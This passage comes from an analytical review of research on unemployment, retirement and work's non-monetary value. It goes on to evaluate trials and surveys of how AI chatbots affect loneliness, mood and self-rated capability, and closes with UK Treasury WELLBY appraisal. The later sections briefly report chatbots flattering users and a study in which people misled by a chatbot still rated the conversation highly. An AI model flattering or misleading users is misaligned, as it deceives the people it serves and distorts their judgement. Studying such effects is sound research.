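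In a later study, *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) recruited workers in Germany at high risk of losing their jobs and followed them from month to month, using experience sampling to record their feelings. Among those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell between the last month of work and the first month without it. Daily feelings and the sense of meaning did not change immediately. This counts against the idea that meaning vanishes with the job, but the participants already knew their jobs were at risk, so some of the harm may have come earlier.

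Studies of feelings disagree more than studies of life satisfaction. Some diary studies reviewed by Lawes and colleagues found that unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain, while others found that they enjoyed themselves more. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021), which used British data, found no clear difference in mood between employed and unemployed people doing the same things, but work was again among the least enjoyable parts of the day.

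Job loss can be harmful even when people's days are ordinary. Chan and colleagues cite a study of plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state. Mortality among the workers who lost their jobs was 79 percent higher than expected in the year of the closure and 11 percent higher twenty years later.

### What a job provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things they may not notice until they lose them: a structure for their time, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Another psychologist, David Fryer, thought the main harm of unemployment came from poverty, because people without money can't plan or control their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people partly supported both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of low well-being, but status, time structure and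 shared purpose also mattered, while social contact did not.

Pay and work usually disappear together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated them among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally take jobs. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for work. On about three days a week, they spent around two and a half hours walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. A second group received the same money for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka.

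Work raised a standardized index of mental and social well-being by 0.21, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The workers became less depressed and less stressed, and they did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. But life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups, so a study that measured only life satisfaction would have missed most of the advantage of work over cash.

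The researchers also tested several explanations for the benefit. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference, and the workers hardly socialized more than the cash group. The best-supported explanation is that work made people feel more valuable to their families. This was mainly true of men, who felt more valuable with work and somewhat less valuable with cash alone. Women felt more valuable in both groups.

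After eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers, who were very poor, one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it unpaid, and many of them turned down 200 taka for a much easier task so they could keep working. The share of workers who turned down the money was 66 percent in the abstract and 55 percent in the detailed results, a majority in either case.

Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere, and the camp was an extreme setting. Nearly four-fifths of the participants had symptoms of depression at the start, and without work they often sat idle. A laid-off accountant in Munich could join a choir or coach a football team. But the experiment also suggests that a replacement for work needn't fill the week, since the refugees benefited from less than eight hours of work a week. Similarly, Chan and colleagues report that the benefits of volunteering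 for older people appear at about one hour a week and grow little beyond two, though healthier and more sociable people may also be more likely to volunteer.

Lottery winners are the best evidence that people in rich countries want more from work than money. In several American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 percent kept working after their win. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, too little for most people to retire on. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Swedish winners often used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work fewer hours.

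The choices of lottery winners who keep working show that many people like having a job when their friends have jobs too, but not that they would be miserable without one. A winner who quits may have nobody to spend the day with while their friends are at work. Some winners may also keep their jobs in case the money runs out. If everyone had the money to quit, more people might do so.

### Whether people chose it

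The experience of retirees is the main reason for optimism. In large American surveys, more than 90 percent of them say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found little change in well-being for about 70 percent of them, a dip followed by a recovery for about 25 percent, and an improvement for the rest. No group had a lasting decline, although the study covered only people who lived for at least eight years after they retired.

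Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel that they were forced out, by illness or a layoff for instance, and they fare worse than those who chose to leave. The difference remains when researchers adjust for health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, their well-being depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, below those who worked only because they needed the money.

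Retirement also does harm that satisfaction scores may not capture. Researchers who compared countries with different pension ages found that early retirement causes a significant loss of memory and other mental abilities. On a capability view, a retiree who can no longer understand a contract is worse off in that respect, even if they are content.

People who receive income without working also depend on whoever provides it, which can limit their choices later. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for men, partly because many women gave up years of paid work to raise children. Whole populations can face the same risk, as the Gulf states show. Government employees in Arab countries report higher life satisfaction than private employees,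 and in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often responded to protests with repression. Chan and colleagues see this as a warning for people who would depend entirely on the state or a few owners of AI. This seems right, and neither GDP nor life satisfaction would reveal the danger while the payments continued.

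### What other people expect

When long-term unemployed people reach retirement age, their days stay much the same, but nobody expects them to have a job any more. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used this change to isolate the effect of social norms. They followed 696 such people in the German panel survey. Average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 in the last year before retirement to 6.47 in the first year after. Among people who retired from a job, it stayed at about 7.2.

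The unemployed people's incomes also rose by about 6 percent when they retired, but at a slope of 0.4 that would raise their satisfaction by only 0.02 points. The improvement was clearest for men. They were 0.29 points less satisfied during their last spell of unemployment than during their years in work, but after more than a year of retirement they were at least as satisfied as when they had worked. Among women, only those who had also been unemployed earlier in life gained significantly.

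The norm of working probably accounts for much of the gain in well-being when unemployed people retire, since few other changes in their lives could explain so large a gain. But Hetschko and colleagues go too far in concluding that failing to meet this norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. They reason that retirement doesn't restore a timetable or colleagues, but it does replace unemployment benefits with a pension and end any pressure to look for work. Looking for work was the least pleasant activity in the diaries of unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. The researchers adjusted for active job search but not for the worry of being made to search, and they studied only retirees who didn't want to work again.

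Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment hurt people less if their partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, were also out of work. An analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger social norm to work.

### If most people stopped working at once

If almost nobody had a job, people might not feel ashamed of not having one. The table compares the groups in these studies with a society in which AI does most of the work.

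| Group | Income | Was it their choice? | Do most people around them work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Falls sharply | No | Yes |
| Retirees | Partly replaced by a pension | Usually | Not people their own age |
| Lottery winners | Rises | Yes, and most keep working | Yes |
| Dependent spouses | Comes from a partner | Sometimes | Often |
| Gulf citizens in state jobs | Comes from the state | They still have jobs | Yes |
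| Refugees who received cash | Rose a lot, for eight weeks | No | No |
| People after AI takes most jobs | Depends on who shares the gains | Mostly not | No |

Retirees are the closest comparison for social expectations, but they have careers behind them, and most stopped working when they wanted to. The refugees best match the lack of choice, and few people around them had regular jobs either. Work still improved their well-being about two years after they had fled to the camp. They may have brought their expectations about work from Myanmar, particularly the idea that men should provide for their families. If so, such expectations can last for years even where hardly anyone can meet them.

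Job losses from AI are also unlikely to come all at once. Suppose AI takes a quarter of jobs over five years and the government replaces all the lost pay. The people who lost their jobs would still live among neighbours who go to work, so the social norm of working would apply to them almost in full. They would also have less reason than today's unemployed to expect another job. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction especially sharply among people with poor job prospects. Those who kept their jobs might suffer too, since high unemployment sometimes makes employed people feel less secure. Life satisfaction could therefore be lowest partway through the change, even if GDP was growing quickly and nobody had lost income.

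Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a universal basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". They recommend giving people a say in how they leave work, and offering volunteering, civic roles or state-provided jobs to those who want them. They left out trials of basic income because most participants work or need to, so their conclusion is an inference from other groups. The German trial, in which €1,200 a month brought a lasting rise in life satisfaction, suggests that money can help people a lot when they remain free to work, but no such trial can show how it affects people who have no job to go to.

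Stevenson agrees that income alone gives people little sense of meaning, but she says people have found meaning in other roles before. Paid work became a source of identity for many people only recently. For generations, law and custom kept most women out of well-paid work, and these women built their lives around children, neighbours, congregations and skilled work at home. She thinks societies could give more recognition to carers, coaches, volunteers and friends, so that people's dignity depends less on a job. She doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Many men who lost steady jobs as manual work declined also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents and neighbours.

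Retirees show that the kind of life she describes is possible. Her history of housewives is less reassuring. Before household appliances, the women who found meaning outside paid work were doing work their families couldn't manage without. When appliances took over much of that work, many women felt that what remained had no compelling purpose, which Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Friedan recommended education, civic life and creative work as well as jobs, but much of what followed was paid employment. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. People who lose their work to AI might not have the option of other paid work.

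## What has AI done to people's well-being so far?

Researchers have not yet found a large effect of AI on average well-being in either direction. The best experiments show small changes in loneliness and almost none in mood or general well-being. But these experiments lasted only a few weeks, and some used AI that is now well out of date.

Randomised experiments are the most convincing evidence, because chance decides who uses AI and how. Studies that follow the same workers or users over time are weaker, but they do show what changed. Comparisons at a single point in time can't separate the effects of AI from the reasons people use it. People's own opinions of what AI has done for them are the weakest evidence and also the most positive.

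### Going without AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI, as earlier researchers had done with Facebook. The researchers, from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. A randomly chosen half had to go without AI assistants for 14 days. The rest had to stop for only one day, so that everyone had agreed to give up AI and both groups would have similar ideas about the study's purpose. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

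Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. In a line of 100 people ordered from least to most lonely, an effect of that size would move the middle person about four places toward the least lonely end. The two-week group also met more people face to face and reported more social support, and they worked about as many hours as the one-day group. Their mood and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly.

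Only about 3 percent of the participants' conversations with AI were about relationships or personal reflection, so it may seem odd that a productivity tool could make people lonelier. The researchers suggest that people keep in touch partly by asking each other for help, and some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. This explanation is plausible but has little support. Only 8 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help that AI would otherwise have given, and 42 percent reported little or no change in social life.

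Dropout is a bigger worry. In the two-week group 86 percent finished, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. The trial understates the benefit of stopping if the loneliest people in the one-day group were the most likely to quit, and overstates it if the least lonely were. The researchers reweighted the results to account for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they measured. They also designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small effect on mood.

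The payment of $40 a week probably didn't limit the trial to people who cared little about AI, because the median user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey would have given up chatbots for a month for about $11. But the trial will have missed the keenest users, such as the 12 percent in that survey who refused $500.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the people who had gone without it for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Those last two gains had not appeared at the end of the trial, and only 442 people answered the follow-up, so both findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

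### Giving people a friendlier chatbot

Other trials assigned people to different kinds of AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, run by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished. All the chatbots were versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers made warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern of activity inside it. The warmest versions joked, confided and tried to make friends, while the coldest were formal and distant.

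The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, or about 0.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial whether people would have been better off without one.

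The researchers did compare these people with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. Those who had discussed politics for a month ended up in slightly better emotional health than the one-time users, but those who had discussed their feelings did not. This comparison is weak because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. They did randomly assign topics within the month-long trial, where the people who talked about their feelings finished 0.06 standard deviations below those who talked about politics. That result is mildly discouraging for people who turn to a general-purpose chatbot for comfort.

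The warm chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones, but the lift shrank over the weeks. People also found the warm chatbots more engaging, but that gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment grew, however. People became sadder about conversations ending, and 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For such people, the chatbot's monetary value could rise from week to week while the benefit recorded in a mood diary shrank.

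*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

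People with a voice chatbot ended slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. The differences were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Loneliness and time with other people both fell a little across all the groups. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so the chatbots may not be the cause, and the researchers say a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines.

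The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. They set a minimum of five minutes and let people decide how much longer to stay. A man who has just moved to a new city may talk to a chatbot for half an hour because he is lonely, and his loneliness may get worse that month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that daily time with AI made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, although those who had held an account for longer benefited more.

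Averages may also hide effects on a small group of users. According to MIT Media Lab's summary of its work with OpenAI, even among heavy users of voice mode, only a few had emotional exchanges in a large share of their conversations. If chatbots harmed or rescued one user in a hundred, a trial with 981 people would include about ten such users.

### When a chatbot is meant to comfort

Products designed to provide company or comfort have better results, at least in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without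 one.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a relationship that had ended. The study aimed to recruit 220 British and American adults and measured their distress a week after the session. The session reduced distress, but the comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so half an hour of attention from anyone might also have helped.

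When the alternative is a person, chatbots look worse. In one study in the review, texting every day with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. (The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.)

This helps reconcile the companion experiments with the trial in which people gave up AI. A chatbot may leave someone less lonely if it replaces an evening of videos, but lonelier if it replaces a phone call to a sister. The short experiments fix in advance what the chatbot is compared with. In ordinary life people choose what it replaces, and some evidence suggests they choose badly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, though people whose friendships are already failing may keep a companion longest.

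### German workers before ChatGPT

Experiments on chatbots don't measure how AI affects people through their jobs. The best-known study of workers is an IZA working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023). It uses about 166,000 answers from some 16,000 people in the German panel survey between 2000 and 2020.

The researchers measured exposure to AI by occupation. In 2020 the survey asked workers how often they dealt with digital systems that process things like speech, images or text. It avoided the term "AI", which many people would have understood differently. The researchers counted an occupation as exposed if its rate of weekly use was above the median. They classified each worker by the first occupation the survey had recorded for them, so that people who later moved into or out of AI-heavy work wouldn't distort the comparison.

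German firms began adopting AI in earnest around 2015, so the estimate is

effect = change among exposed workers since 2015 − change among other workers since 2015.

Suppose average life satisfaction rose from 6.80 to 6.90 among exposed workers and from 6.80 to 6.98 among the rest. The estimated effect of AI would be 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, even though both groups became more satisfied. The method assumes that without AI, satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Their trends matched before 2015, which supports this assumption, but anything else that hurt office workers more during the study period, including the first months of the pandemic, would count as an effect of AI.

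The 2023 paper found that life satisfaction among exposed workers fell by about 0.04 standard deviations relative to the others, or roughly the 0.08 points in the example. Their job satisfaction also fell, and they worried more about their job security and finances. The paper found no significant effect on mental health. It estimated that the drop in life satisfaction was about 13 percent of the harm from unemployment. If life satisfaction rises by 0.4 points per unit of log income, an 18 percent pay cut would lower it by the same amount, and a 7 percent rise in GDP would offset only a third of the drop. For the workers concerned, an effect too small to notice in one person could therefore still outweigh the gains from a respectable growth forecast.

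The same researchers reached a different conclusion in the version they published in 2025, which found no significant average effect on well-being and slightly better physical health among exposed workers. Small negative effects still appear when exposure is based on workers' own reports, as it was in 2023, so the conclusion depends on how exposure is measured.

The self-reports have the advantage of recording what people actually used. But they come from a single year at the end of the period, and they may partly identify jobs that had become more digital in general. In 2019 only 6 percent of German firms used AI, while the 2023 paper classed 62 percent of its sample as exposed, so many "exposed" workers may have had little or no contact with it. If the harm was real, much of it may have come from fear of AI. A cautious reading of the two versions together is that AI had little effect on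 the average German worker's satisfaction up to 2020.

Neither version covers the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 2023 paper also left out everyone who started work after 1999, to make sure that AI hadn't influenced the remaining workers' choice of occupation. Its youngest workers were in their late thirties by 2020, so it doesn't cover people now looking for a first job.

### Six months in the lives of Claude users

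Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) followed users of a much newer AI, the company's own chatbot, Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, 624 of whom responded again in September, and matched their answers with records of how much they had used Claude. Most studies rely on people's guesses about how much they use AI.

Anthropic's survey of Claude users asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and capability. Anthropic uses "capability" to mean how able people feel, which is much narrower than Sen's meaning. About 70 percent of users said in March that life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the findings. Time spent on Claude's chat service was almost unrelated to any of the four measures, even among the heaviest users.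 People who used AI on purpose, and felt in control of how much they used it, scored higher on all four.

| | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of the differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

(The last column is the square of the correlation.)

Deliberate use predicts life satisfaction better than hours of use do, but it still predicts very little. Some people also give high ratings whatever the question, which would create a correlation by itself. When Anthropic adjusted for this habit, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The links with self-knowledge and relationships held up better, but causation could run the other way. People who know themselves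 well may find it easier to decide when a chatbot is worth using, and people with few friends may use one without thinking about it.

Only self-rated capability changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The biggest drop, 0.12, was on the statement about building new skills and knowledge.

Among users aged 18 to 24, a score fell by 0.27, but reports disagree about which one. Huxiu and Faisal say it was the whole capability scale, while *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), says it was the statement about new skills. The whole scale is almost certainly right, because all three describe the young people's fall as three times the overall one, and the overall fall was 0.09 for the whole scale and 0.12 for the statement about new skills.

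Whether AI caused the fall is much less clear. There was no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and it's normal to feel less capable in the first weeks. Only 28 percent of the original group answered the second survey, and they may have been unusual. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall either. According to Ifeng, those who used it more than before felt slightly more capable. That is evidence against the idea that each extra hour of use makes people feel less capable, but seeing what AI can do could still lower a young programmer's confidence, even if they rarely use it.

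Anthropic also had its AI interview 535 users about their skills, and 80 percent described at least one that they had gained or improved. Fifteen percent described one that had decayed, such as writing code line by line or thinking without help. The share was 25 percent among 18 to 24 year olds and 7 percent among people aged 45 and over. Sixty-nine percent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on the AI, so much of the new skill would disappear without it. Users who had lost a skill, or handed it over to AI, didn't rate their own capability significantly lower than other users rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, their ratings wouldn't measure how well they would manage without it.

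Relationship scores didn't change over the six months, which is compatible with the trial in which people became less lonely without ChatGPT. Anthropic's participants were already using AI in March. If AI had reduced the time they spent with other people, most of that reduction could have happened before the first survey, and their scores would then have stayed flat.

Outside experts had mixed reactions. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, who objected that Anthropic had written its own questions instead of using tested ones that were easy to find. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but thought the results matched his own observations. Allem's criticism is more damaging, because the choice of questions makes the scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

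### Comparing users and countries

Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026 in which daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to have at least moderate depression. Anthropic's users, by contrast, were about as satisfied with their lives as the public. Neither comparison is strong evidence of how AI affects well-being. Depressed people may turn to a chatbot at night, when nobody else is awake. Many of Anthropic's users pay for Claude, and people who can afford a subscription tend to be more satisfied whether or not they use AI.

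Comparing countries has the same problem. A study of 137 countries by Zhao and others found a negative association between AI and well-being. But rich Western countries adopted AI quickly, and well-being in the West was already falling relative to other regions, so any technology that spread there first would appear to make people unhappy. A national average also can't show whether the people who became less satisfied were the ones using AI. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI caused harm, though it gives researchers a reason to look for it.

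### What people think AI has done for them

When asked directly, 79 percent of the 1,025 Americans surveyed for MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) said AI's overall influence on their lives had been positive, and about 4 percent said it had been negative. Fewer reported a positive influence on their work (64 percent) or personal life (67 percent).

These answers don't measure the effect of AI on a person's life, which is the difference between their life now and the life they would be leading without it. They have seen only the first. A man who gets a good lamb recipe from a chatbot doesn't know that he would otherwise have called his sister to ask and talked with her for an hour. The trial that took AI away could detect losses like this because it had a comparison group.

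In Anthropic's study, opinion and measurement differed within one group of users. In the interviews, 80 percent had a positive attitude to AI and the same share reported gaining or improving a skill, yet the average score for feeling capable went down. These results could both be accurate, since a person can learn something new and still feel less sure of themselves. But with a survey of opinions alone, AI would have looked like a clear success. Opinions can also miss benefits. Older people who dislike AI might say it has done nothing for them, without ever learning that it helped a radiologist find their tumour.

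A very large sample doesn't correct for bias in who is interviewed or how. In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes, fears and experiences. ThePrint points out that they were all active users, that the questions about positive visions came first, and that the interviewer was a version of Claude. People who had tried Claude and found it useless or upsetting had mostly stopped using it, so most of them weren't interviewed.

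Opinions are still worth collecting because they show what people value and fear in AI, and researchers should talk to the 4 percent who report harm. But users' reports can be unreliable even about harm. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people whom a chatbot had misled often rated the conversation highly.

### Do old results apply to new AI?

Several of these studies found little or no effect on well-being, but they are too limited to show that AI in general has little effect. The German data end before most people had used a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the best available because they needed to adjust its inner workings. Fang and colleagues' participants spent an average of five minutes a day with GPT-4o. Today's systems can carry out long, complicated tasks by themselves, and a trial of such brief use couldn't have detected how people are affected when software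 does most of their work or teaches their child mathematics better than the school does.

Chatbots are becoming friendlier as well as more capable. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendliness rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In the trial, participants became most attached to moderately friendly chatbots, and typical models in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

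Findings of harm go out of date too. In the spring of 2026, 8 percent of women's conversations in Anthropic's study contained clearly flattering replies, compared with 2.6 percent of men's. By September the figures had fallen to 1 percent and 0.5 percent, which Anthropic attributes partly to its efforts to make Claude flatter people less. Participants in the spring and in September were in effect using different products, so if flattery lowers well-being, a study from the spring would overstate the harm users face now.

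This objection applies least to the reduction in loneliness among people who gave up AI, because the trial that found it ran between May and July 2026 and let the comparison group use their usual assistants. But this was a single trial, with a small effect and a 20 percent dropout rate. A second trial with the same result would be more useful than more opinion polls.

### Who is missing from the research

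Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed research on AI and well-being and found that only 28 percent of the studies were quantitative. Of all the studies, 44 percent portrayed AI's effects as positive and 46 percent as negative, but these figures mostly reflect what researchers expect. Researchers tend to be optimistic about income and health, and pessimistic about inequality, jobs and relationships.

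The few studies of subjective well-being leaned slightly positive, at 46 percent to 41 percent, possibly because, according to the review, many of them tested tools built to make people feel better. A trial of a wellness app is a fair test of that app, but it provides little evidence about the office assistants and search engines most people use, which aren't designed to make users happy. The review's searches stopped at the end of 2024, so it misses the newest trials, but those don't fill the largest gap in the evidence.

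Almost every study of individuals described here follows people who use AI or work near it. Only about 1 percent of the studies in the review looked at the people AI systems depend on, such as badly paid data labellers, many of them in poorer countries, and communities beside the mines and data centres. Surveys of ChatGPT users won't show how these people are affected. The wages may make some of them better off, while others may be losing their water or sleep.

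## How do governments use well-being in their decisions?

Evidence about AI and well-being can affect policy only if governments can weigh well-being against money. The UK Treasury does this by putting a monetary value on a point of life satisfaction. Other governments publish lists of well-being indicators and try to plan their budgets or laws around them.

### What a point of life satisfaction is worth

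UK government departments must compare a policy's expected costs and benefits before they spend large sums or introduce regulations. This is called appraisal, and *The Green Book (2026)* is the government's guide to it. In 2021 HM Treasury added instructions for including life satisfaction. The unit is the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Half a point for one person over two years is also one WELLBY, as is a tenth of a point for ten people over one year. The standard value of a WELLBY is £13,000 in 2019 prices. Officials should also try £10,000 and £16,000 to see whether the result changes.

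The low figure comes from health policy. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in full health. The government valued it at £70,158 in 2019 prices, using surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average. HM Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead, so a year in full health is worth seven points:

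£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

HM Treasury's choice of 1 is partly guesswork. In a small British study, people put the point at which life stops being worth living at around 2, and using that figure would raise the price to £11,693. HM Treasury chose a lower score because many more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people can have other reasons to stay alive, such as their children.

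The high figure comes from income. If life satisfaction rises by *b* points per unit of log income, one more pound raises it by *b* ÷ income, so a full point is worth income ÷ *b*. HM Treasury used average earnings of £30,673 and a *b* of 1.96, from a 2021 study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara:

£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

It then rounded the two results and took the midpoint.

The income figure is easier to dispute. A *b* of 1.96 is nearly five times the slope of 0.4 that Oparina and colleagues found for similar people in the same country, and more than three times the effect they cite for Swedish lottery winners. If money raises satisfaction less, a person needs more of it to make up for a lost point, so a slope of 0.4 would give a price of about £77,000. HM Treasury acknowledges that the values are very sensitive to the effect of income.

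The low figure is defensible. It doesn't depend on the effect of income, and HM Treasury cites a 2018 study in which a one-off loss of about £9,000 lowered life satisfaction by a point for a year, which also implies a price of about £10,000. A price of £77,000 would make a year at a life satisfaction of 8 instead of 1 worth about £540,000. That is more than seven times what the government says a year of full health is worth, so hospitals would look like poor value compared with almost anything that made people more satisfied with their lives.

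But this justifies £13,000 as a consistent rule for spending a limited budget, not as a measure of how income affects people's well-being. Anyone comparing AI's effects on incomes and jobs would do better to convert income changes directly into life satisfaction than to use the £13,000 figure.

The value officials put on a WELLBY also rises as the country gets richer. They increase it in proportion to prices and to real GDP per head raised to the power of 1.3. If AI doubled real GDP per head, a WELLBY would go from £13,000 to about £32,000 before inflation. Under this rule, a government would give well-being more weight against money during an AI boom, because an extra pound matters less to richer people.

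### When officials may use it

Life satisfaction is not the first method officials should reach for. HM Treasury gives an order:

1. Use the government's existing method if there is one, as there is for health, crime and air quality.
2. Otherwise use the market price, if the market works well.
3. If there is no good price, look at people's choices, such as paying more for a house in a quieter street.
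4. If no such choices exist, or people tend to misjudge what will make them happy, use a good study of life satisfaction.
5. If there is no such study, describe the effect in words, with numbers where possible.

The exception for misjudgement could matter for AI. If people valued a chatbot less after a month without it, as Facebook users did, officials would have reason to look at users' life satisfaction instead of what they would pay for it.

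HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and in natural experiments, where an outside event determines who is affected. It has much less confidence in studies that compare different people at one point in time, and "almost no confidence" in very small trials of trivial changes. Weaker evidence can help officials choose their aims and draw up options, but it shouldn't go into the main calculation.

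Life satisfaction is also the wrong measure for small or passing effects. If an AI system saves each of a million callers four minutes on hold, nobody's overall judgement of their life will change, but the time is worth something, so officials would have to value the minutes directly.

When the whole purpose of a policy is to improve well-being, officials can compare options by their cost per WELLBY, without putting a monetary value on a WELLBY. HM Treasury illustrates this with two hypothetical programmes for patients in deprived areas. Eight weeks of support costs £2,000 a person, or £3,158 per WELLBY, while twelve weeks of group activity costs £550 a person, or £1,000 per WELLBY. The group activity is therefore better value. A health service could compare a counselling chatbot with a human counsellor in the same way, once researchers had properly tested both.

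### An invented example: AI in a call centre

Suppose a department installs an AI system in a public call centre. The system listens to every call, tells staff what to say and sets the pace. The 2,000 staff become less satisfied with their lives, by 0.3 points for two years:

2,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 1,200 WELLBYs

1,200 × £13,000 = £15.6 million

Suppose the system also saves £18 million over the two years, after its own costs.

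| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a WELLBY | £10,000 | £13,000 | £16,000 |
| Loss to staff | £12.0m | £15.6m | £19.2m |
| Savings | £18.0m | £18.0m | £18.0m |
| Net benefit | £6.0m | £2.4m | −£1.2m |

The system is worth having at the central price per WELLBY but not at the high price. The answer changes at £15,000, which officials call the switching value.

(The table leaves out inflation and discounting, which gives later effects less weight. Officials discount money by 3.5 percent a year but well-being by only 1.5 percent, because a point of satisfaction, unlike a pound, doesn't matter less to people who have become richer. Over two years this hardly affects the result. After 30 years, £100 of savings counts as £36, and £100 of well-being as £64.)

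A fall of 0.3 is large but believable. In European data that HM Treasury cites, people with a lot of autonomy at work are 0.23 points more satisfied with their lives than others, and people under high time pressure are 0.11 points less satisfied. A system that removed that autonomy and added that pressure could account for the whole fall. But these figures only compare different workers, so HM Treasury has low confidence in them. To include the £15.6 million in its main calculation, the department would need stronger evidence, such as a trial that gave the system to a random half of its teams first.

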